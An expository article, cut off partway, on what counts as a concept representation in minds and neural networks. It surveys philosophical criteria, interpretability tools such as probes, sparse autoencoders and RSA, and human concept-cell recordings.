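# What counts as a concept representation, in minds and in neural networks

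## What is meant by a concept, a representation and a network's internal state

In cognitive science, a concept is a mental representation of some thing, kind or property (birds, danger, sameness) that a thinker can reuse across thoughts. Neuroscientists look for concepts in brain activity, while researchers who study artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, look for them in the numbers that a network computes between input and output. This search predates today's models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internals, cites work from 1986 in which Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors discussed how a network could spread its representation of a concept over many units. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers catalogued a wide range of information that they could read from networks' internal states. Barez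 and colleagues caution that researchers must still be careful about what they infer from the mere presence of information.

A report that some part of a brain or a network "represents danger" can mean several things, depending on what its author takes "concept" and "represent" to require. Disciplines differ in how they use both words.

### Concepts and conceptions

Psychologists and philosophers have used "concept" both for the mental representation that refers to, say, birds and for all the information a person has stored about birds. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, an encyclopedia entry for cognitive scientists, uses "concept" only for the representation and calls the stored information a "conception".

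In this vocabulary, much of the psychology of concepts has been about conceptions. The earliest idea was that people store a definition, a set of individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions, such as "unmarried eligible male human" for a bachelor. But few concepts have a satisfying definition, and experiments counted against the idea that people use definitions to sort things. Eleanor Rosch proposed instead that people store a prototype, a set of properties that members of a category typically have. A penguin has enough of these properties to count as a bird, though people sort atypical members more slowly and with more mistakes. In exemplar theories, people instead store a few remembered instances, such as a metal spoon and a wooden one, and judge membership by similarity to them. Theory-based accounts add causal knowledge. For example, children reliably say that an animal born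 a skunk stays a skunk, even after it comes to look and behave like a cat.

Most researchers now accept that people rely on prototypes, exemplars and theories, and that they switch between them even when thinking about the same subject. So there is no single body of information that people use whenever they think about birds, for example. The philosopher Edouard Machery concluded that there are no concepts. Shea concludes, more mildly, that one type of representation gives the thinker access to a mixed store of information, and that the thinker uses different items from it on different occasions.

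A conception can also be wrong while the concept still refers to the same thing. Someone who thinks arthritis occurs in muscles still has a concept of arthritis, the inflammation of the joints, which is why a doctor can correct them. Two concepts can also refer to one thing. Babylonian astronomers had one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star, and did not realise that both referred to Venus.

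The distinction also matters for networks. Suppose an internal state is strong when a network processes text about robins and weak when the text is about penguins. That looks like a typicality effect, and it would be evidence about something like a conception, but it would not settle whether the state refers to birds or to small animals that live in gardens.

### Vehicle and content, type and token

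Philosophers call whatever does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. In a printed map of Toronto, the vehicle is the ink lines, which can smudge or fade, and the content is the layout of the streets. A thousand copies of the map are a thousand tokens of one type.

In a brain, candidate vehicles include the firing rate of a neuron and the pattern of activity over a population of neurons. In a network, they include the activity of single units and the directions described below. A person who thinks about birds on Monday and again on Tuesday produces two tokens of one representation type, and Shea uses "concept" for the type. Saying that a brain or a network has a concept is therefore a claim about what many separate occurrences have in common, which no single recording can show.

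Machine-learning researchers often use the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay for people who study network internals, collects examples from an influential 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues. In some passages features are parts of the network, joined by weights, while in others they are things in a picture that a neuron detects, such as a dog's head. It seems clearest to use "feature" only for the vehicle, meaning a unit or direction that researchers treat as one candidate representation, and "content" for what it stands for. Loose talk of features also hides the fact that contents could be of many kinds, including objects, properties and relations, a point that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) takes from the philosopher David Chalmers.

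### Two uses of "representation"

In machine learning, any internal state between a network's input and its output counts as a representation, whatever it does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, repeats the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that if every causal intermediary is a representation, we learn almost nothing about a system from being told that it works by means of representations.

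According to Shea, cognitive scientists have no strong consensus yet on what a representation is. He describes a family of theories on which representations are internal entities that help a system perform some task. On these theories, representations have relations to the world that the system can exploit, such as correlation, and they interact with each other in internal processes.

An invented case from Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, shows why the richer sense of "representation" is useful. Developers have trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. It wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model has classed "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion may be false, but it is a real explanation. It presupposes that some state inside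 BERT stands for the part of speech of each word, that this state guides the verdict, and that here the state was wrong. Calling the state a representation in the weaker sense implies none of this. Harding notes that many explanations of how language models behave implicitly rely on the richer sense. Her claims are about representations in components of a system, not about what the system as a whole believes or thinks.

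From here on, "representation" means what cognitive scientists mean by it, an internal state that stands for something and guides behaviour because it stands for that thing. "Activations" are the numbers a network computes, whether or not they stand for anything.

### Inside a language model

A language model operates on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "To be or not to", the token "be" should have the highest probability. To produce longer text, a program adds a probable token to the sequence and runs the model again. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives philosophers a fuller account of how these models work, though only a few of the details matter for claims about concepts.

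Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that does not yet depend on context. Its layers then revise the vectors in sequence. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes a weighted combination of information from other tokens, with larger weights for the more relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a head might carry information from "class" to the position of "it". Each layer also contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes the vector at each position separately.

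The outputs of these parts simply add up. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, write the vector at the last token after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that arrives from the layer below and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Since a layer can only add to it, whatever an early layer contributes stays available to later ones unless some later addition cancels it. A researcher can stop the computation at any layer and any token and read off $h_\ell$. That list of numbers is an activation. The stopping point also cuts the network in two: an upstream part that turns the input into the activation, and a downstream part that turns the activation into the output.

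An activation with several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. If $v$ is a vector of length one along the line, the dot product $h \cdot v$ gives how far the activation lies along the line. Much current research treats this distance as the strength of a concept. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026), for example, describes concept vectors as a standard way to measure concept representations under the linear representation hypothesis, which assumes that networks encode concepts as directions. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes that much of the work on controlling models relies on the same assumption.

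One way to find such a direction is to compare average activations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel a given emotion. They averaged the residual-stream activations over the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. This subtraction yields a vector whatever the texts are, so the vector is only a candidate vehicle to test.

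These directions form during training, and no engineer places them in the model. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, using an optimisation procedure that adjusts the weights, the numerical strengths of the network's connections, to improve its prediction of the next token. In post-training, they train it further on example prompts and responses, and on human rankings of its answers, so that it behaves like an assistant. Whatever represents a concept in the finished model is a by-product of this training, and researchers have to work out its content afterwards.

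### Three lists of criteria

How would anyone tell that a candidate really is a representation of a concept? Tests that researchers already run on networks suggest three working criteria. Sofroniew and colleagues checked that their emotion vectors activate in many kinds of text, and that adding a vector to the model's activations shifts the preferences it reports. They also held the wording of a prompt nearly constant while they varied a dose of painkiller between safe and dangerous levels, and found that the vectors followed the change in meaning. Opiełka and colleagues looked for the reverse, states that stay much the same when the language or format changes and the concept does not. Put in general terms, the criteria are:

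1. Reliable presence: the state appears across the many contexts in which the concept bears on the input.
2. Abstraction: the state follows the meaning of the input, and stays the same when only the wording, language or format changes.
3. Causal role: changing the state changes the output, in ways that fit the supposed content.

Harding starts from philosophy instead, with conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse. Her definitions need a little notation. A task $D$ is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. For an input $s$, the activation is $h(s)$, and $h(D)$ is the whole pattern of activations, one for each input in the task. $Z$ is a property of inputs, such as the part of speech of a word. The pattern $h(D)$ represents $Z$ if three criteria hold:

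- Information: $h(D)$ bears information about $Z$.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform task $D$.
- Misrepresentation: the activation $h(s)$ for an input in the task could, in principle, get $Z$ wrong.

The pattern carries the information, not the single activation, because a single message is informative only relative to a scheme for decoding it.

Yetman gives four conditions. An internal state $R$ of a system $S$ represents $z$, which may be a property, an object or anything else, if all of them hold:

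- Information: $R$ carries information about $z$.
- Exploitability: $S$ can exploit that information.
- Behaviour: by exploiting it, $S$ becomes capable of robust behaviour related to $z$.
- Role: $R$ plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour, which is to say a causal role in the mechanism that produces it.

The map of Toronto is Yetman's own example. If its owner could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, it would still carry information about streets, but the owner could not exploit that information. "Robust" means that the behaviour survives small changes in circumstances, including changes that never actually occur. The role condition limits what counts as a representation. A map also carries information about the ink the printing works had in stock, but its owner does nothing involving ink supplies, so the map does not represent them.

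| Requirement | Working criteria | Harding | Yetman |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state carries information about the content | Reliable presence | Information | Information |
| The state stays the same across surface forms | Abstraction | No | No, though behaviour must be robust |
| The system can draw on the information | Not separately | Part of Use | Exploitability |
| The state affects behaviour | Causal role | Use | Behaviour and Role |
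| The state can be in error | No | Misrepresentation | No |
| The state recombines freely in thought | No | No | No |

All three lists include information and an effect on behaviour as criteria. They overlap because, as Millière and Buckner find, naturalistic theories of content have converged on an information condition and a use condition. Millière and Buckner add that a genuine representation must be capable of being incorrect, which puts them nearer to Harding than to Yetman. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also includes misrepresentation as a criterion, alongside information and use. Yetman deliberately leaves it out because the same map can lead to reliable success or reliable failure, depending on how its owner reads it.

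Only the working criteria include abstraction. Harding's definitions depend heavily on the choice of $D$. If every input in the task is an English sentence, a state could meet all her criteria and still be absent when the same content appears in French. Yetman's robustness requirement comes closer to requiring abstraction, but it concerns the system's behavior, and a system might behave the same way across languages while using different states.

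Harding and Yetman also disagree about scope. Under Harding's criteria, a state represents something relative to one task. Yetman objects that this gives up too much explanatory power, since a map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre and also how they get between any other two points in the city. Harding and Yetman also make different claims about the logical status of their criteria. Harding offers hers as building blocks for a theory of representation and denies that they are necessary and sufficient conditions. Yetman offers four criteria as jointly sufficient but takes no position on whether they are necessary, so a state that fails one of them might still be a representation.

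The last row of the table, on free recombination, has "No" in every column. Many theorists require concepts to recombine freely, a requirement that philosophers following Gareth Evans call the generality constraint, but Harding and Yetman set out to define only representation. Concepts and representations do differ. For example, English speakers hear a categorical difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, but Shea observes that hearing it does not require a representation of /r/ that could figure in deliberate thinking.

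## Carrying information reliably across contexts

Harding, Yetman and the working criteria all start by requiring that a representation carry information about what it represents. A state that bears no relation to danger cannot represent danger. In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe this relation as statistical dependence. An internal state carries information about something in the world if the two vary together, and not by coincidence.

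### Mutual information

The standard measure of this dependence is mutual information. Let $Z$ be a property of the input, such as whether a passage describes danger, and let $R$ be the state of a neuron, unit or feature. Then

$$I(R;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R)$$

Here $H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$ is the entropy of $Z$, the average uncertainty about $Z$, in bits, before observing $R$. $H(Z \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after observing $R$.

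Suppose that half of all passages describe danger, so that $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. A feature is either on or off, and it matches $Z$ 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions. Whichever state the feature is in, there is still a 10% chance that it is wrong, so

$$H(Z \mid R) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. Being right nine times out of ten removes only a little over half of the uncertainty. The measure also ignores which way round the feature works. A feature that goes off for every dangerous passage and on for every harmless one carries the full bit.

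The result depends on which inputs go into the calculation. If every passage in a collection describes danger, $H(Z)$ is zero and no state can carry any information about danger there. Pooling inputs from different contexts can also hide a context where a feature fails. Suppose danger might come up in ten equally common contexts, such as medicine, driving and chess. One feature detects 90% of the dangers in each context. Another detects all of them in nine contexts and none in the tenth. Both have an overall hit rate of 90%, but only the first is present in every context, so a test of reliable presence needs separate results for each context.

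### Hits and false alarms

A feature's reliability depends on its hit rate, the share of cases with the concept in which it fires, and its false-alarm rate, the share of cases without the concept in which it fires. When a concept is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than hits.

Suppose a concept occurs in 1 passage in 1,000, and a feature has a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. Out of a million passages, 1,000 contain the concept, and the feature fires on 900 of them. It also fires on 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 passages. So it is right in 900 of 10,890 firings, or about 8%. To be right half the time, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%.

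A balanced test set would hide this, because with equal numbers of passages with and without the concept, the same feature would be correct about 99% of the times it fired. Mutual information also hides it. The concept is so rare that $H(Z)$ is only about 0.011 bits, and the feature removes nearly half of that, almost the same proportion as in the earlier example. Most of the reduction comes from passages where the feature doesn't fire, which are very unlikely to contain the concept.

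Machine-learning researchers call the hit rate "recall" and the share of firings that are correct "precision". In the example, recall is 90% and precision is 8%. Looking only at the passages where a feature fires most strongly gives some information about its precision at high activation levels but none about its recall.

### Probes and usable format

Nobody can directly calculate the mutual information between danger and an activation with thousands of dimensions. Researchers train a probe instead. They collect inputs with known labels, run the network on each, and save the activation $h$ from one layer. They then fit a small classifier that predicts the label from $h$, and test it on inputs that played no part in the fitting. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property has the form

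$$p(Z = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting adjusts $w$ and $b$. The vector $w$ picks out a direction in the space of activations, and so a linear probe is also a way of finding a candidate vehicle.

The probe's average error gives a lower bound on the information that $h$ carries about $Z$. If the error is the cross-entropy loss, the average surprise of the true labels given the probe's predictions, then it cannot be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$ on average. Harding uses this fact to define the Information criterion in practice, by which a pattern of activations bears information about $Z$ if someone can find a probe with a low enough loss. A probe that fails shows much less, since a better one might succeed.

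But allowing the probe to be arbitrarily complex creates a problem. A network computes its activations from the input, so no activation can carry more information about the input's properties than the input does. If we judged by mutual information alone, the raw text would be the best place to look for the concept of danger. Similarly, the retina's output already contains information about which object someone is looking at, as Baker and colleagues point out, but in a form that needs a great deal of further processing before it can guide action.

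Later visual areas make this information easier to read. *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling* credits James DiCarlo and colleagues with the hypothesis that each stage of the visual pathway makes responses less tangled. On this account, responses to different objects overlap in complicated ways at first, but by the end a simple boundary can separate them. *Searching for visual features that explain response variance of face neurons* cites recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the pathway, in which responses to different objects remained well separated even when the experimenters varied the objects' size and position.

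Researchers often require information to be linearly readable, not just present, because a neuron, or a unit in the next layer, roughly takes a weighted sum of its inputs. It could therefore extract in one step whatever a linear probe can. This makes linear readability a reasonable test of whether information is in a usable format, but finding out whether anything downstream uses that information requires intervening on the activations.

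### Has the probe just learned the task?

A probe's success may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of 45 labels and kept it in every context. Nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to encode these arbitrary labels, so a probe could do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

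Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe was slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but it could also learn most of the random labels. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech.

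Control tasks can also change the ranking of layers. Linear probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). One explanation is that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe there can score higher by memorising each word's label. Which layer better represents parts of speech is unclear from these numbers.

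Later researchers disputed the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is nothing like language, because "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb but always has the same label in the control task, where the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its probe, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on a control task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring probes by how compactly they encode the labels, and reports that this removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

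The objections seem right about the details, and selectivity would not work well as a universal score. But the original worry still applies, because high accuracy from a powerful probe shows only that the information is somewhere in the activations, and there was little doubt about that already.

### Decoding from brain scans

Neuroscientists face the same question when they interpret brain scans. In multivariate pattern analysis, they train a classifier on patterns of activity across many small volumes of the brain, then test whether it can tell which condition produced a new pattern. *Canonical template tracking*, a methods paper, states the usual interpretation, that decoding significantly above chance gives researchers information about the content of brain representations.

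Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum. They argue that it is false because decodability is a poor guide to what neural patterns represent, although better-justified versions of the inference may be possible. *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* also rejects the claim that the method reveals which patterns represent the categories experimenters choose.

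The dictum could go wrong in three ways. A classifier will use any difference between conditions, so if the pictures of snakes in an experiment happen to be darker than the pictures of flowers, it can succeed by detecting brightness. It also combines signals from the whole scanned region, and there may be no part of the brain that combines them that way. Finally, accuracy can be significantly above chance even when the classifier extracts very little information. With two equally common conditions and errors balanced between them, 60% accuracy corresponds to about 0.03 bits of information out of a possible 1.

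### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find properties that somebody has labels for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for a network's features without deciding in advance what they are. This approach is motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. This could work if only a few features are active at once.

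The autoencoder is a second network. It takes an activation $h$, computes a long list $f$ of feature strengths, most of them zero, and tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In these equations $\sigma$ usually sets negative values to zero. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when each feature fires, and each column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds when it does. In the classic version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

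$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The penalty pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from few features. The formula doesn't take meaning into account, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for, often by having a language model read the passages that activate the feature and write a description.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines two ways that features can fail to match concepts. One is feature splitting, in which a single feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. "Mathematics", for example, might split into "algebra" and "geometry". In one case from the paper, an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, had one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Splitting is a nuisance for anyone who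 wants a single feature for a concept, but the pieces are still easy to recognise and recombine.

Absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one, is a worse problem. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with "s" and did so fairly well, but it did not fire on "short". A different feature, specific to the word "short", fired instead. This second feature's component along the "starts with S" direction was only about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount. When the researchers removed that component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

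The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Because "short" starts with "s", an autoencoder could fire two features whenever the word appears, one for each fact. Suppose their directions are at right angles and each has length one. Firing both at strength 1 gives a penalty of 2. A single feature that points halfway between them can produce the same sum at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of only about 1.41. Chanin and colleagues showed the effect in a toy model with four features. When all four fired independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When one could only fire together with another, the autoencoder's feature for the more general one failed to fire whenever the specific one was active.

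Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested for it, including hundreds released by other researchers. Changing the sparsity didn't eliminate it. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders that allowed few features at once, and low precision and high recall in those that allowed many. None of the features matched an ordinary linear probe. The absorption rates they report are probably underestimates, because their measure counts only cases in which the main feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly takes over.

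The linear probe classified "short" correctly, and the model could spell the word, so the activation contained the information but the autoencoder's feature failed to capture it. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the corresponding content on that input. This matters for detecting deception, because a network could represent deception even when a single "deception" feature is inactive.

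### Untrained networks as a baseline

If a method finds meaningful features in a trained network, it should find fewer in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models, the same models before training, and copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then had a language model describe a sample of features from each autoencoder and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features fired.

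In many settings, trained and random networks had similar scores. The exception was a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random starting vector, so that "short" on one line had nothing in common with "short" on the next. There the scores fell to around chance. This suggests that the scores reflected information about which word was present, which a network can carry without learning anything. Random weights scramble an input consistently, so even in an untrained network a feature can fire whenever "short" appears and carry information about that word.

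Heap and colleagues examined what the features responded to and found a difference between random and trained networks that standard scores did not detect. Features in random networks mostly fired on one word or a handful of words at every depth, while features in trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers.

The evidence is mixed. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which such scores clearly separated trained from random networks with a single layer, and they also found a wider gap for their smallest models. They also cite a study of chess-playing networks, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks. They attribute the difference to the fact that language already comes in rare, meaningful units (words), which a random network will preserve. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not appear in the input in that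 form.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, in another they fixed the encoder, and in a third they let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The best of these came close to normal autoencoders on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for how well a single feature could identify a labelled concept. Korznikov and colleagues note that when there are tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

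They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could check how many the autoencoders recovered. In the more realistic of two settings, where some features were far more common than others, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. But three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, while the fourth recovered 43%.

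These results are a serious problem for anyone who treats a good interpretability score as proof of a concept, but they are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders in general than they may seem. The random version that reconstructed best was the one whose directions could move. Each direction could rotate up to about 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), which leaves room for quite a lot of learning. With a fully fixed decoder, the explained variance of one type of autoencoder fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

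### Why information is too cheap

Suppose a feature passes all these checks, with many hits, few false alarms, a linear format and a clear margin over random baselines. It still might not represent anything. Smoke carries information about fire, and carries it fairly reliably. As Yetman notes, the formula for mutual information is also symmetrical, since

$$H(Z) - H(Z \mid R) = H(R) - H(R \mid Z)$$

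Fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. But representation normally runs in only one direction, as when a portrait represents its sitter.

Baker and colleagues point out that if carrying information were enough for representation, causes and effects would always represent each other. A person's heart rate would represent their excitement, and green leaves would represent past sunlight. They treat this permissive usage as the first of three levels at which scientists talk about representation. They defend it for some research purposes because it lets people study the statistics of a network's activations without first settling a philosophical argument. But it cannot explain what is special about the states a brain uses to keep track of the world.

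Requiring a representation to carry more information does not help much. A higher threshold would rule out faint correlations, but heart rate may well track excitement better than many individual neurons do. Heart rate seems to lack the right role in the system, and a stronger correlation would not give it that role.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) argue in *What does it mean to represent?* that a state can carry information about something and have effects without representing it. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the second indicates that the first has fallen, and it knocks over the third. Yet calling it a representation of the first domino adds nothing, since the fall of the second is enough to explain the fall of the third. They conclude that a representation must be able to occur without the thing it represents, as when a person imagines a snake in an empty room or mistakes a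 piece of rope for one. A simple count of hits and false alarms would count both cases as false alarms. If they are right, a state that could never occur without its cause would not be a representation, even though it would get a perfect score for reliability.

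## Abstraction over words, languages and formats

A feature could reliably detect danger in English passages about medicine, driving and chess, yet stay inactive when the same passages are translated into French or any other language. It would seem wrong to say that this feature represents danger, since danger isn't specific to English. The feature lacks invariance, which means staying the same when surface form changes and the concept does not. Surface form is the particular wording, language, format or image that expresses the content.

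### Stability and sensitivity

Suppose an input expresses concept $c$ in surface form $f$, and let $r(c,f)$ be the state it produces. Invariance combines two demands:

- Stability: $r(c,f) \approx r(c,f')$ when $f$ and $f'$ are two forms of the same concept.
- Sensitivity: $r(c,f)$ differs clearly from $r(c',f)$ when $c$ and $c'$ are different concepts.

A representation can easily be stable across forms of one concept, or sensitive to changes of concept, without being both. A unit that always outputs zero is perfectly stable but can't distinguish any concepts, while the raw text of the input differs between concepts but also between wordings of the same one. A test should therefore compare different forms of one concept as well as different concepts, and the difference between forms should be much smaller than the difference between concepts.

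The state $r$ is usually only part of an activation. A model that has to answer in French must encode the language as well as the topic, so its whole activation can't be identical for French and English prompts. Claims of invariance are normally about some component, such as how far the activation lies along one direction, and the rest can vary.

Invariance is easy to confuse with how general a concept is. "Animal" is a more general concept than "penguin", but a state that responds only to the printed English word "animal" is less abstract, in the sense used here, than one that responds to penguins in photographs, line drawings and Spanish prose.

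A state could also pass a test of invariance because training has linked it separately to each form in the test. It might respond only to "danger", "Gefahr" and "péril", and testing it with a new description of a dangerous situation would show this. Some memorising is unavoidable because words are arbitrary, and nobody could work out from English that the Finnish for "dog" is "koira". A more telling test is whether a system can learn something new about dogs in English and then use it in Finnish. If it can, the two words probably lead to a common state.

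Confounds are harder to rule out. Descriptions of danger tend to sound urgent, so a feature that detects urgency could respond to them in ten languages. Testing more languages would not help, because translators preserve the urgency too. Researchers can instead vary the suspected confound separately, or change the meaning while keeping nearly everything else fixed, as Sofroniew and colleagues did by varying the dose of painkiller in their prompts.

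### Representational similarity analysis

Researchers can't match a brain with a network, or two networks with each other, neuron by neuron. Instead, they can use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare patterns of similarity. They measure which inputs produce similar states and test whether a hypothesis predicts those similarities.

Imagine a layer with only two units and four one-word prompts, two in English and two in French. The activations are (0, 0) for "dog", (0, 4) for "chien", (3, 0) for "bridge" and (3, 4) for "pont". The first step is to measure the distance between every pair of activations:

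| | dog | chien | bridge | pont |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| **chien** | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| **bridge** | 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **pont** | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The second step is to write down the distance matrix each hypothesis predicts. If the layer organises prompts by concept, the distance should be 0 for dog–chien and bridge–pont and 1 for the other four pairs. If it organises them by language, the distance should be 0 for dog–bridge and chien–pont and 1 for the rest.

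The third step is to correlate the six measured distances with each set of six predictions. Researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which compares only rank orders. Here the correlation is about 0.87 for language and exactly 0 for concept.

This layer does encode concepts, and its first unit is perfectly invariant to language, at 0 for both words for dog and 3 for both words for bridge. The correlation for concept is zero because the second unit, which tracks language, varies over a slightly wider range. If the range were 4 for concept and 3 for language, the two correlations would swap. RSA measures how much each factor shapes the overall layout of the activations, while a probe measures whether a factor can be read from them at all, so a layer can score low on one and perfectly on the other.

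Real studies use many more inputs. The pairs are not independent, because each input appears in many of them, so researchers can test significance by shuffling the labels of the inputs many times and counting how often the shuffled labels produce a correlation as high as the real one.

### Concept cells

The best-known biological evidence comes from people with severe epilepsy whose doctors implanted electrodes to find where their seizures start. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight of these patients, with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. The researchers first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each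 person, building, animal or object that had made a neuron fire.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded 993 units, some single neurons and others small groups of neurons that the equipment could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average a responsive unit reacted to under 3% of the pictures. To measure invariance, they calculated how well each unit's firing separated pictures of one subject from all the others. The score is the probability that a random picture of, say, Jennifer Aniston produces more firing than a random picture of anything else, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fifty-one units passed their test, with a median score of 0.94. One unit in the hippocampus scored 1.00 for seven photographs of Aniston on her own.

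Responses to names are stronger evidence of abstraction than responses to photographs, because photographs of one person look somewhat alike, while a written name has no visual property in common with a face. A unit in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not for other people dressed as Catwoman. Only eight of the 132 responsive units (6%) reacted selectively to both an individual and that person's name, so this degree of abstraction was unusual. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* defines them as neurons that respond to different pictures of a person or object and even to the written and spoken name.

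A third patient had a unit that responded to the Sydney Opera House, its written name and the Baha'i Temple. This patient thought both buildings were the Sydney Opera House. The unit grouped pictures as the patient did, which suggests that "same concept" in the stability demand has to mean the same concept for the thinker. By that standard, we shouldn't expect a Babylonian astronomer's brain to have been in the same state for the morning star and the evening star, even though both are Venus.

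The evidence for sensitivity is weaker than the evidence for stability. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two individuals, or to an individual and an object. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. According to *An extension of the localist representation theory*, a neuron that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name also fired weakly for Whoopi Goldberg. Perhaps some of these cells respond to a network of associations rather than to one individual. Each session lasted about half an hour and included roughly 90 pictures, so nobody knows what else would have made a given cell fire. Quian Quiroga and colleagues acknowledge this and explicitly avoid claiming that any neuron codes for only one thing.

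Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether a neuron's response to a person changes with the situation the person appears in. Nine patients learned short stories, each with a time, a place, a person and an event. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and meets Jackie Chan, who compliments the narrator's shirt. Each session had four stories, two for each of two people or, in some sessions, two places.

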